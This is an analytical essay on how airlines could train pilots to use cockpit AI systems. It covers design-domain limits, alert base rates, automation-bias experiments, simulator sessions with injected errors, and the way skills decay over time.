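Pilots need to know which data a system uses, because even a good network can give a bad answer from old information. If a diversion assistant's runway data are a month old, it may recommend a runway that has since closed.

Pilots also need to know what else in the cockpit uses the same data as the AI. EASA notes that two pilots may get their weather information from different sources of varying quality, and says they should use the same one. It is harder to notice when two displays agree because they share a source, and so provide only one piece of evidence.

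Airlines may adjust a system to suit their operations, and EASA suggests telling pilots about such changes before they fly. This would be especially important for a diversion assistant that weighs safety margins against cost. If the airline gives heavy weight to passengers' connections, the top-ranked airport may be the most convenient acceptable one rather than the one with the best weather, and a pilot who doesn't know this could easily misread the ranking.

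The course should then specify which tasks the system does and which the crew do. EASA proposes the term "human-AI resource management", by analogy with crew resource management, and lists misunderstandings about who is doing what among the errors designers should prevent. With the diversion assistant, the system might compare runway lengths and fuel, while the crew request the latest weather and read the notices about closures.

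After this part, a pilot should be able to trace any output to its sources and name the related tasks the crew must still do. An instructor can test both by removing an input. For example, if the weather link failed 40 minutes ago, the pilot should say which parts of the recommendation are still usable and who will now get the weather information.

### How much machine-learning theory pilots need

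People disagree about how fully training should explain a system. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* takes the most sceptical view, that theory alone will never let pilots follow an advanced assistant's reasoning. EASA is more hopeful and describes what users learn in training as "latent explainability", which they can draw on later to work out why the system did something. This knowledge would be most valuable for Level 1A systems, such as a traffic display, because EASA doesn't require them to give special explanations in flight. ECA and IFALPA want pilots to understand accurately how each system works.

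Part of the disagreement is over whether "how it works" means the system's inputs, tasks and limits or the mathematics behind it. Research on conventional automation supports teaching the inputs and limits, but learning the mathematics would probably not help pilots predict an error.

A reasonable test is whether a pilot who knows a piece of theory would act differently on some flight. At least three ideas pass it:

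- The system learned from examples, so an unusual scene is a reason for suspicion even if the display looks normal.
- The system is frozen, so rejecting a wrong output today will not improve tomorrow's.
- Designers choose the threshold for an alert, and for a given network they can only reduce missed detections by accepting more false alarms.

Layers, weights and training algorithms don't meet the test, so the course can leave them out. The remaining material would probably fit into an hour. Instructors need somewhat more, since they have to answer questions and explain errors that the course doesn't cover.

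A related dispute is whether AI calls for new skills. In Revolution.Aero's *Algorithm anxiety*, Stella Hughes of the training company CAE says the behaviours expected of pilots who work with automation shouldn't change, only the training tasks. Ziakkas and colleagues think incremental updates won't be enough. Neither side offers data, and CAE has a commercial interest in its own approach to training. Hughes's view seems right for an overrun alert or a traffic display, which pilots will use much like existing equipment. It is less convincing for a Level 2B assistant that gives reasons for its recommendation, because today's pilots have never had to debate a recommendation with a machine.

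### Limitations

Engineers define a design domain in measurable terms, some of which mean little to a pilot. EASA includes image brightness and contrast in the domain of a camera-based landing system, but no cockpit instrument shows them. The course has to translate such terms into conditions that pilots can see or look up, such as low sun ahead, haze or snow on the runway. The manufacturer should supply these conditions from its own tests, since an airline that guesses them may leave out one that badly affects the system.

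Known failures are easier to teach if the course separates missing outputs from wrong ones, and failures with a warning from those without. Each combination calls for a different response. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) makes similar distinctions in a safety assessment for a joint project of Daedalean and the FAA.

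| | The system gives a warning | The system gives no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Output missing | Use another source | Don't take silence as an all-clear |
| Output wrong | Discard it, even if it looks plausible | Find the error by comparing the output with an independent source |

EXP-18 covers the column with warnings, which are of two kinds and need different procedures. A domain warning means that nobody has shown the system to work in these conditions. The crew should stop using the system even if its output matches what they see, because the match may be luck and may not last. A confidence warning concerns a particular output, so a crew with time to spare can wait for the next output or check this one against something else. Close to the ground there is no time for that, so either warning should lead to a go-around if the crew need the guidance to continue. The procedures should also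 list what the crew must check before relying on the system again, since an output that disappears and returns may look the same as before.

Pilots need to know what a confidence indication refers to. A figure of 90% could be the chance that an object is an aircraft, the chance that a position is accurate to within ten metres, or the chance that an airport is the best of those the system compared. The course should teach pilots which meaning applies, what the figure leaves out, and in which conditions the manufacturer checked it. If the manufacturer checked it only in good light, pilots shouldn't use it to decide whether to trust the system in poor light.

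Alex Fiorini, a pilot, told a business aviation safety meeting in October 2026 that pilots must know when cockpit automation stops helping, as Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* reports. Before take-off, pilots should be able to use the route, forecast and arrival time to identify some of the points where cockpit AI will probably leave its design domain, and say what they will use instead. In flight, they should be able to carry out the urgent-warning procedure from memory.

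### Appropriate use

Pilots should consult an assistant when they have time to check its answer. It may help if they first name one or two options of their own, because people who see a recommendation first often don't consider alternatives. Researchers have not yet tested this with cockpit AI, but naming options takes only a few seconds. According to Ryan, the FOR-DEC assistant is intended to give traceable reasoning. That would make its answers easier to check, provided the crew verify the facts in the explanation and don't just judge whether it sounds reasonable.

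Crews may have to act on an urgent alert before checking it, but when the assistant recommends a diversion airport, they should at least check the airport's weather, runway and opening hours against sources that the assistant didn't use.

Crews also need rules for switching a system off. EASA mentions an off switch as a possible safeguard, so that wrong outputs don't distract the user. But a crew who switch off a traffic detector after two false alerts also lose its true ones. They should say aloud that it is off, agree which of them will spend more time looking outside, and decide when to switch it on again. If they forget to switch it back on, the next crew may think a blank display means there is no traffic.

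Training should teach pilots which questions they should never ask an assistant. A diversion assistant that compares runways and fuel may have no data on whether the airport has enough fire cover or whether a nearby hospital can treat a sick passenger. A text or voice interface makes such questions tempting because it will accept almost any question. Pilots also shouldn't ask an assistant to confirm a decision they have already made and then count its agreement as a check, especially if their question showed which answer they wanted.

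The behaviour that Ziakkas and colleagues describe can be as simple as one pilot saying, "I expected Lyon, and it's recommending Geneva. I don't know why." Unlike "that looks odd", this gives the other pilot something specific to investigate. After this part of the course, pilots should be able to say what they have checked a recommendation against and what would make them reject it.

### What an alert means

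Pilots will misjudge alerts if they know how often a system detects a problem but not how rare the problem is. In an invented example, a conflict with another aircraft occurs on one approach in 500. A traffic detector catches 95% of these conflicts and gives a false alarm on 2% of approaches without one.

Over 10,000 approaches, there will be 20 real conflicts, and the detector will catch 19. On the other 9,980 approaches it will give about 200 false alarms. Only 19 of its 219 alerts, or about 9%, are real. Bayes' rule, used earlier for a silent detector, gives the same result:

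$$P(\text{conflict} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.002 \times 0.95}{0.002 \times 0.95 + 0.998 \times 0.02} \approx 0.087$$

A pilot who flies 400 approaches a year would get about eight false alerts and, on average, less than one real one. A pilot who has only heard "95% detection" might expect nearly every alert to be real, and after a few months could easily conclude that the detector is useless.

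If there is no time to check the alert, the crew should break off the approach even though the alert is probably false, unless a TCAS advisory requires a different action. The alert has raised the chance of a conflict from 0.2% to nearly 9%. At that probability, going around is the better choice as long as ignoring a real conflict would do more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless go-around, and a collision would do far more harm than that.

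A crew with a minute to spare can check first. Suppose a second source, such as a display based on transponder signals, shows 80% of real conflicts and also shows a conflict in 1% of cases where there is none. If it confirms the alert, the chance of a real conflict rises to about 88%. If it shows nothing, the chance falls to about 2%, which is still nearly ten times what it was before the alert. The crew can reasonably continue for now, but they should keep looking. These figures assume that the two sources fail independently. A pilot's eyes would be a weaker check on a camera in low sun, since glare affects both.

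The share of real alerts also changes a lot with the situation.

| Situation (invented figures) | Real conflicts | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach | 1 in 500 | 95% | 2% | 9% |
| Busy airfield without a control tower | 1 in 50 | 95% | 2% | 49% |
| Ordinary approach into low sun | 1 in 500 | 40% | 10% | 0.8% |

Pilots should not do these calculations in flight, but they should remember that most alerts about rare events are false, that acting on one can still be right, and that the same alert is more credible in some places than in others. In low sun, neither an alert nor its absence gives the crew much information, and a good procedure would have them stop relying on the detector before the approach begins.

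The figures also show that training alone is not enough. If crews went around after every alert, they would abandon about one approach in 46. Few airlines or controllers would tolerate that for long, and crews would soon start ignoring alerts. The manufacturer would have to reduce the false alarms.

### A syllabus for a camera-based landing system

EASA's concept paper describes Daedalean's visual landing system in enough detail to build a syllabus around it. The system is for general aviation, so a version for airliners would need its own design domain and course. The pilot selects one of the runways that the network finds in the camera image, or the system takes the runway from the flight plan. During the final descent, the display shows how far the aircraft is from the chosen path, sideways and vertically, much like a conventional radio landing aid. Every output comes with an uncertainty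 and a flag that shows whether it is valid, and the system can also signal the pilot to abandon the landing.

EASA classes the system as Level 1A because it only gives information. Its failures could still rank as hazardous.

| Part | What to teach | What the pilot can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | The network locates the runway in the camera image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from it. The pilot selects the runway and flies the aircraft | Explain where the guidance comes from, and confirm that the selected runway is the right one |
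| Limitations | The system works for hard-surface runways, in daylight and good visibility. Uncertainties and validity flags don't reveal every error | Decide before the approach whether to use the system, and carry out the procedure for each flag |
| Appropriate use | The guidance adds to the view from the window and doesn't replace it | Name the independent check in use, abandon the approach if the two disagree without explanation, and never continue on the guidance alone after losing sight of the runway |

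No confidence indication would reveal that the pilot has selected the wrong runway. If the pilot selects the left-hand of two parallel runways instead of the right-hand one, the system can guide the aircraft to it accurately, with a small uncertainty and a valid flag. The course should therefore teach pilots to check the runway selection separately from the quality of the guidance.

Training should also explain carefully what the network's uncertainty estimate means. The network estimates the uncertainty that comes from the image itself, for example from blur. A low estimate therefore means that the image is clear, but the network could still be wrong if the image shows something unfamiliar. A separate detector looks for images unlike those in the training data, but it can miss some of them, and Balduzzi and colleagues include examples of such false negatives.

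Pilots should also learn that the camera's image can differ from their own view. The test camera had a fixed aperture and exposed each image for at most five thousandths of a second, so its images looked darker than the scene did to the eye. At dusk, a runway might look fine to the pilot when its image is too dim for the network. Trees hid the corners of one runway in the camera image. A pilot can easily imagine where a hidden corner is, but the network has to estimate its position from what remains visible. An instructor could show pilots such images next to the view from the cockpit.

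EASA suggests checking the system's outputs independently against satellite positioning and, where available, the radio landing aid. It proposes this as a way to choose which data to record, but pilots could make the same comparison during an approach. However, the system also receives satellite position data, so the manufacturer would have to explain how the system uses them before pilots could treat satellite position as independent. In daylight and good visibility, the best check is usually the runway itself, along with the lights beside it that show whether the aircraft is too high or too low.

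The list of known failures will be incomplete at first. In March 2021, the project team flew 18 approaches in Florida over two flights. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well and that they understood the cases where it failed. But a fault that occurs on one approach in 100 has about an 83% chance of not appearing in 18 approaches. Pilots therefore need to cross-check habitually, even where the course lists no particular danger, and the airline has to add new failures to the course as it learns of them.

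### Chatbots and AI tools on pilots' tablets

Pilots can already get AI answers without any new aircraft equipment. Most airline pilots carry an electronic flight bag, a tablet that holds manuals, charts and performance calculations, and many also have a general chatbot on their phone. If they use the chatbot to prepare or conduct a flight, it becomes cockpit AI, although no aircraft certification has covered it. The second issue of EASA's concept paper does not yet cover language models either.

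In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested a chatbot in a flight simulator with 23 volunteers, most of them private pilots. Each flew a light aircraft alone from a mountain airport in extreme heat, in scenarios modelled on real accidents. One group could ask questions of a language model with access to the aircraft's manuals. The other group received short, unprompted alerts from a system the researchers had built from accident reports.

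In the first scenario, the engine reached 2,500 revolutions a minute on take-off, below the minimum of 2,650, and the only safe response was to abandon the take-off. Nobody in the chatbot group did so, but 80% of the pilots who received alerts did. In the second scenario, the engine worked normally. Everyone in the alerts group climbed clear of the mountains, compared with 36% of the chatbot group. Arnold and colleagues say that the chatbot led directly to two of the crashes, which they blame on made-up answers.

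The comparison doesn't show that chatbots make flying more dangerous overall, since no group flew without help and unaided pilots might have crashed just as often. The researchers were also testing their own alerting system, in scenarios that suited it well. The chatbot used a 2024 model, and current models would probably make fewer errors. But even with a better model, a pilot has to think of the question, and someone who hasn't noticed that the engine is turning too slowly has no reason to ask about it.

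Searching an airline's own manuals is a more promising use of AI. HeliOps' *The questions to ask in before buying into aviation AI* gives the example of a crew who learn from a warning while taxiing that one of their flight management systems has failed, and need to know whether they may take off. The software company Web Manuals launched an AI search tool for such questions in April 2024. In a 2026 forum thread, *AI reading our manuals*, an anonymous pilot says that AI connected to the actual manuals now gives exact references, which a pilot can verify in five seconds.

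A reference makes checking much easier, but a five-second check may not be enough. Suppose the tool finds a paragraph that allows take-off with one system failed. The paragraph might apply to a different variant, or a condition on the next page might rule it out for the planned destination. The pilot would see a correct quotation and still reach the wrong answer. Crews should use these tools to find the right page, then read it, including its exceptions.

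AI can also change information before it reaches the pilot. Diego Magrini, an aviation consultant quoted by Revolution.Aero, estimated that training a model to rewrite official notices about closures and hazards in plain language would cost only a few hundred dollars. According to the article, users might not realise that AI had processed the text. If the model omits a closed taxiway, the pilot sees a shorter list with no sign that anything is missing. EASA wants users to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Airlines should likewise tell pilots when AI has processed a flight document, and keep the original notice one tap away.

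Existing policies leave large gaps. In the United States, a rule from the FAA (2014) bans airline pilots from using phones, tablets and laptops for personal purposes while at their stations on the flight deck. The rule predates modern chatbots, and asking one about the approach ahead is hardly personal use. Loganair's *Can I Use Generative AI* is a general company policy rather than a cockpit rule. It lets the Scottish airline's staff use its corporate AI tools with company data, and other tools if they share nothing personal or confidential. ECA and IFALPA warn about made-up answers but don't say what a pilot may ask a chatbot.

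IFALPA's *Electronic Flight Bags* (2018) says that a tablet should not be able to write to critical aircraft systems, and this principle still applies. It would stop a chatbot from changing a take-off speed by itself, but a pilot could still type in a wrong speed that the chatbot had supplied. An airline that allows these tools should name the approved ones, restrict them to times of low workload, and forbid crews to take performance or fuel figures or emergency procedures from a general chatbot. After training, a pilot should be able to trace an approved tool's answer to the original text and confirm that the text is current and applies to the aircraft. If the tool gives no reference, the pilot should be able to continue with the paper or electronic manual.

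## Practising with wrong outputs in the simulator

Experiments suggest that pilots should experience a system's errors as well as learn about them in class. A course can tell pilots that a camera-based landing system sometimes lines up with a taxiway, but Sarter and Woods found that pilots don't always use what they know. Warning people about a failure helps a little, and experiencing one helps more, though mostly against the same kind of failure. Nearly all of the experimental evidence comes from students using conventional automation.

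### Warning people about automation bias

Skitka tested warnings on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. They did the same tasks with the same aid as the 80 students described earlier. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Some students were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others were told they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them. This group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they had to.

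Explaining the bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, but telling people to check had no significant effect. Even the best group followed more than four in ten wrong instructions.

The explanation had no measurable effect on omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and neither the type of training nor a second crew member made a significant difference. One plausible reason is that an instruction on the screen can remind people of the warning, whereas a missing message can't.

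The students took the test soon after their training, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. In a study of professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues found no measurable effect from brief training about the bias. Such training takes little enough time to include in a course, but an airline shouldn't rely on it.

### Meeting failures during training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared a warning with direct experience. They had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and later excluded one for not following the instructions. An aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis, which the students could check against tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

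All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half of them and worked perfectly for the other half.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. This is a very large effect on omission errors, even allowing for groups of only about a dozen. The students who had experienced misses also opened more readings while no alarm was showing, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the others.

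When the aid missed another fault later in the test, only 22% of the warned students missed it too, and the gap almost disappeared. They had learned from one failure what the warning had not taught them. In an aircraft, that first failure could cause an accident, which is a strong argument for letting pilots experience it in a simulator.

However, experiencing misses did not reduce commission errors. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The groups had also checked earlier diagnoses equally thoroughly, looking at about 60% of the relevant readings.

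An earlier experiment in Berlin, also with 24 people, used the opposite kind of failure, with the aid giving some participants false diagnoses during training. Bahner and colleagues reported that these participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but did not check the system more often while the aid was silent. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked less, so more checking should reduce commission errors, though the reported improvement was in checking itself.

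Another experiment tested 45 people in a similar simulation a week after their training. They had trained with an aid that worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults or missed them. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned to doubt the aid when it reported no fault, but not when it gave a diagnosis. The training had also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

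In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a larger sample of 88 engineering students. Before using the aid, all the students learned to diagnose faults without help and passed a test. The researchers told them always to check the aid's diagnoses. For half of the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The next five or 20 diagnoses were correct, and then every student received a wrong one.

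Only two of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis followed this one, compared with nine of the other 44. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. This is the best evidence here that experience reduces commission errors, but it is fragile, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if the numbers had been three and eight.

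The early failure also sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses for that trust to recover. Their checking stayed high throughout, at 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for students who had not met a failure. An airline would also want its pilots to keep checking a system they regard as dependable. But these students used the aid for at most two hours on a single day, and pilots would have to keep up the habit for months.

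Reichenbach and colleagues also examined why 11 students followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they had seen, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. The four resemble the pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing. Instructors should therefore ask pilots to say what a second source shows, because a pilot who says only "checked" may have looked at it without taking in the information.

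*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. That is right if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people in every experiment still made errors, but reducing commission errors from 20% to 5% would still be worthwhile. The review's stronger point is that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. Flying for months with a system that is nearly always right is this kind of practice.

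Together, the experiments suggest that pilots need to practise with each important kind of failure. Practising only with a traffic detector's false alarms may not help pilots notice an aircraft that it misses. Bahner and colleagues similarly recommend that training cover every function of an aid and the ways each can fail.

### Why the failures should be unexpected

Airline pilots already practise failures in recurrent training, but they often know what is coming. In an American study published in 2013, 18 airline pilots faced three abnormal events from their regular training, including a stall. They responded well and similarly when the events were presented in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same events came unexpectedly. Because their training was predictable, they had practised responding to problems more than recognising them.

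Surprise can also disrupt skills that pilots have learned well. In a study of startle training, EASA warns that pilots may abandon a familiar procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. This matters for cockpit AI because the correct response to a wrong output is often simple. Airline pilots know how to go around, for example, so the difficult part is recognising that a normal-looking display is wrong.

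A Dutch experiment published in 2018 tested a way of making practice less predictable. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulator that behaved like a light twin-engined aircraft, a type most of them didn't fly professionally. They spent about half an hour practising how to handle engine and rudder failures. Ten pilots met the failures in a fixed order, with many repetitions, and knew in advance what would fail. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures and varied the wind and timing. Before each new problem, they told these pilots only that something would go wrong.

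The pilots with varied practice often took longer to identify the failures during training but did much better in a later surprise test. In that test, one engine lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control.

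These groups were small, and the test came soon after the practice. The failures were also mechanical, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about automation or AI. The groups did not differ significantly in handling another surprise they had not practised for, an airspeed indicator that showed too low a speed. Varied practice seems to have helped pilots understand the problems they practised, without making them generally better at handling surprises. An airline should therefore vary a system's errors in practice, and not expect practice with a landing system to prepare pilots for a wrong recommendation from a diversion assistant.

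### What the West Point comparison can tell airlines

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of trained people receiving AI advice, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were no older than 25 and had attended university.

Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

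In the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and results in practice rounds. (Kahn and colleagues also report 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.) Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers.

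The study found no such advantage for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject correct advice from an algorithm, with rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. But these figures are hard to interpret because they seem to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, who had no reason to reject it. The cadets' rate covers 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 easier rounds with AI advice expected from 236 cadets.

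The comparison can't show that training caused the difference in commission errors, because nobody randomly assigned people to West Point or tested the cadets before their training in AI and military decision-making. The academy also selects its students, and the cadets earned a little course credit for taking part. The public completed the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and AI chatbots became widespread in between.

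The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to rely on advice. Adjusting for practice results should remove some of this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

People with a stronger AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for the other factors. This is slight evidence against AI education as the explanation. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was responsible, and their experiment didn't measure omission errors. The result gives airlines a reason to test training, but little guidance on what the training should contain.

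### A session with ten approaches

None of these experiments trained airline pilots on a machine-learned cockpit system, so the session below is a proposal based on indirect evidence. It uses a hypothetical airliner version of the camera-based landing system described earlier, which also works only in daylight and good visibility. Two pilots fly ten approaches in about 90 minutes, and the instructor resets the simulator to the start of the final descent after each one.

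| Approach | The system's output | Other evidence | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Correct guidance | The radio landing aid agrees | Compare the two at the agreed height, say what each shows, and land |
| 4 | Correct guidance after a late runway change | The radio aid agrees once the crew retune it | Confirm the runway selection, compare and land |
| 5 | Guidance to a parallel taxiway, with a small uncertainty and a valid flag | The radio aid shows the aircraft moving away from the runway centreline | Go around |
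| 6–7 | Correct guidance | The radio aid agrees | Compare and land |
| 8 | Accurate guidance at dusk, outside the design domain, with no warning | The time and the fading light | Stop using the guidance and continue with the radio aid |
| 9 | Correct guidance that the aircraft is too low, although it looks too high | The lights beside the runway also show that it is too low | Correct the flight path and land |
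| 10 | Correct guidance | The radio aid agrees | Compare and land |

Before the session, the instructor tells the crew that the system may be wrong at any point or right throughout. The crew agree on a height at which they will compare the guidance with another source, and on when a disagreement means a go-around. The timetable should not call the session "AI failures", because the pilots would then be looking for a fault from the first approach. Instructors should also change the order of the approaches between crews, because pilots talk to colleagues who have already done the session.

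The first four approaches give the crew time to start relying on the system. Four is very few compared with months of normal flying, but a short run may be enough. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference in commission errors after five and after 20 correct outputs. The fourth approach includes a late runway change because pilots might otherwise learn that an instructor's changes always lead to an AI error.

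On the fifth approach, the crew practise resisting a commission error. Everything the system displays looks normal, so they can discover the problem only by comparing the display with another source. The instructor notes when the mismatch first becomes visible, when a pilot mentions it, and when the aircraft starts to climb. If the crew haven't reacted by 300 feet, the instructor, acting as the tower controller, orders a go-around.

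Instructors could stop the exercise earlier, but pilots may learn from watching an error develop. In an experiment with 40 airline pilots, half let an aerodynamic stall develop before recovering, while the others practised recovering immediately. In a later surprise test, the pilots who had let the stall develop felt more time pressure. They were somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence is mixed, so a crew who react late should also get a chance to react promptly. On the seventh approach, the instructor can give them a different error, such as guidance that is too steep.

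In the eighth approach, crews practise noticing a problem that the system doesn't report. A delay earlier in the simulated flight has pushed the arrival towards dusk. The guidance happens to be accurate, so a crew who keep using it will land safely. The instructor should still treat their continued use of it as a mistake, because in service a run of such lucky landings could teach pilots to ignore the limit.

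The ninth approach tests whether pilots can accept a correct output that surprises them. A runway narrower than the pilot is used to can make the aircraft seem too high. The system correctly shows that the aircraft is too low, and the lights beside the runway confirm this. A crew who have just seen wrong guidance may be tempted to trust their eyes and descend further. Without an approach like this, pilots could do well in the session by rejecting anything unexpected.

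The debrief begins before the instructor reveals which outputs were wrong. Each pilot explains what they expected, what they checked and what the check showed, and the crew then watch a recording. The recording is necessary because pilots can misremember their checks, as they did after the false engine fire. The instructor should spend as much time on outputs the crew rightly accepted as on the errors.

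Ziakkas and colleagues also want debriefs to examine how crews successfully managed confusion. They recommend scenarios in which the AI's behaviour is ambiguous and no answer is clearly right or wrong. Such scenarios could suit decisions about diversions, where experienced captains may reasonably disagree. They would work less well for landing guidance, because pilots can't learn which checks are useful if the evidence never shows which answer was right.

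The same sequence could work for a diversion assistant, but each recommendation would take several minutes to examine. In the wrong recommendation, the assistant might rank an airport first because of an old runway notice. In the surprising but correct one, it might reject the nearest airport because of a closure the crew hadn't noticed.

### Reproducing a network's errors

A simulator can copy an ordinary autopilot because it can follow the same programmed rules. An airline could also run the aircraft's actual neural network in the simulator, but the network would then receive computer-generated images. It might fail because the simulated grass has an unusual texture, yet cope with simulated glare because it is weaker than real sunlight. Pilots would then learn to expect the errors that the network makes in the simulator rather than those it makes in flight.

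Replaying errors recorded in flight avoids this problem, but a recording is accurate only for the path the aircraft originally flew, and a crew in training may turn, climb or slow down. The manufacturer would have to work out from its recordings how the guidance goes wrong at different positions and in different light, and supply this to the companies that build simulators. It would also need to include the uncertainty and validity flag that accompany each error. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, which left out the alarms, show why such details matter.

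The cheapest option is for instructors to invent the errors, which may be good enough for the taxiway example. However, instructors may make the errors too easy to see. If the guidance always jumps when it is wrong, pilots will learn to watch for jumps and may overlook an error that grows slowly. An airline that uses invented errors should at least ask the manufacturer whether they are realistic.

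### How many failures are too many

A simulator session has to contain far more errors than normal flying, or pilots would almost never see one. In the earlier example, the system is seriously wrong once in 10,000 flights and the pilot makes 400 flights a year. Two sessions like the one above would add 20 approaches, two of them with seriously wrong guidance. If the system worked properly on every real flight that year, the pilot would have seen it fail on one approach in 210, nearly 50 times the true rate.

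Pilots who took this experience at face value would trust the system too little and might make needless go-arounds or switch off a useful aid. This is a realistic concern, because Reichenbach and colleagues measured a sharp fall in trust after a single failure. Reassuringly, their participants kept checking after their trust had recovered, but the researchers didn't report how often participants rejected correct diagnoses.

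Instructors can reduce the risk by telling pilots the error rate in service, if it's known, and explaining that the session deliberately exaggerates it. Skitka's results suggest that knowing the rate won't be enough, so pilots also need to practise accepting correct outputs. Some sessions should contain no AI errors, so that pilots can't assume the system will fail.

### Finding the simulator time

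Recurrent sessions are already full of required manoeuvres, so a separate AI session would need extra simulator time. An airline with 3,000 pilots would have 1,500 crews to train, and at 90 minutes per crew, one round would take 2,250 hours, or nearly four months on a simulator running 20 hours a day. Few airlines would add that much simulator time for one piece of equipment that only gives information.

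They could instead move part of the practice to ordinary computers, as the researchers in Berlin did with their students. Pilots could use a tablet or a simple training device to practise comparing sources, recognising when conditions leave the design domain, and judging a diversion assistant's recommendations. None of the experiments shows how well such practice carries over to a busy cockpit, so crews would still need some time in a full simulator.

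An airline can add a wrong output to a simulator flight that its crews already have to complete. For example, in a line-oriented session that includes a diversion for a sick passenger, the assistant might recommend an airport whose runway has just closed. This adds only a few minutes, and the crew encounter the error while busy with something else, as they probably would in service.

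## How recurrent training counters forgetting, skill loss and software changes

A pilot who handled a wrong AI output well in a March simulator session may handle it badly in September. The pilot may have forgotten what to do, lost practice at a task that the system now performs, or trained on a software version that the aircraft no longer runs. More frequent reminders help with forgetting, but they don't maintain a practical skill, and they are harmful if they repeat something that a software update has made false.

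### How fast people forget

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles on what happens to skills that people learn and then don't use. The average loss was 0.95 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee fell to a level that about 83% of trainees had beaten straight after training.

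People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as problem-solving and decision-making (1.15), than on physical ones (0.75). Their accuracy also fell about three times as much as their speed. Recognising and rejecting a wrong AI output is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so these results suggest that pilots' ability to do it may be especially prone to decline.

However, 88% of the results came from laboratories, only three covered gaps of more than a year, and the loss did not grow steadily with time. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later analysis of training closer to real jobs, found a much smaller average loss of 0.38 and again no clear linear link with time.

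The largest review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), is more useful for setting intervals. It combined 1,344 results on skills that involve movement. People who didn't use a skill lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

A simple forgetting curve turns such figures into a comparison of training intervals:

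$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

Here $R$ is the share of the training's benefit that a pilot still has, $t$ is the number of months since the pilot last practised, and $S$ measures how durable the learning is, also in months. After $S$ months, 37% of the benefit is left. Half is gone after about $0.69S$ months, so a half-life of 6.5 months means that $S$ is about 9.4.

| Kind of learning (illustrative) | $S$ | Left after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
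|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, with a half-life of 6.5 months | 9.4 | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| Firmer, with a half-life of 13 months | 18.8 | 85% | 73% | 53% |
| Very well practised (invented value) | 60 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Training every six months instead of every twelve nearly doubles how much fragile learning pilots retain just before the next session. For a very well practised skill, it adds only eight percentage points to retention, and the airline could probably use the time better on something else.

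The curve was chosen for convenience, and nobody has fitted it to pilots using cockpit AI. The 2025 review modelled the loss as a straight line. With the same half-life, a straight line leaves 54% after six months, almost the same as the curve, but only 8% after a year, much less than the curve does. Under either model, a twelve-month gap is too long for fragile knowledge.

### When to schedule a review

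The timing of practice matters as well as the amount. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught more than 1,350 people a set of facts, gave them a review up to three and a half months later, and tested them up to a year after that. As the gap before the review grew, results first improved and then gradually worsened. For a test a year after the review, the best gap was about 5% to 10% of that delay, or 18 to 36 days.

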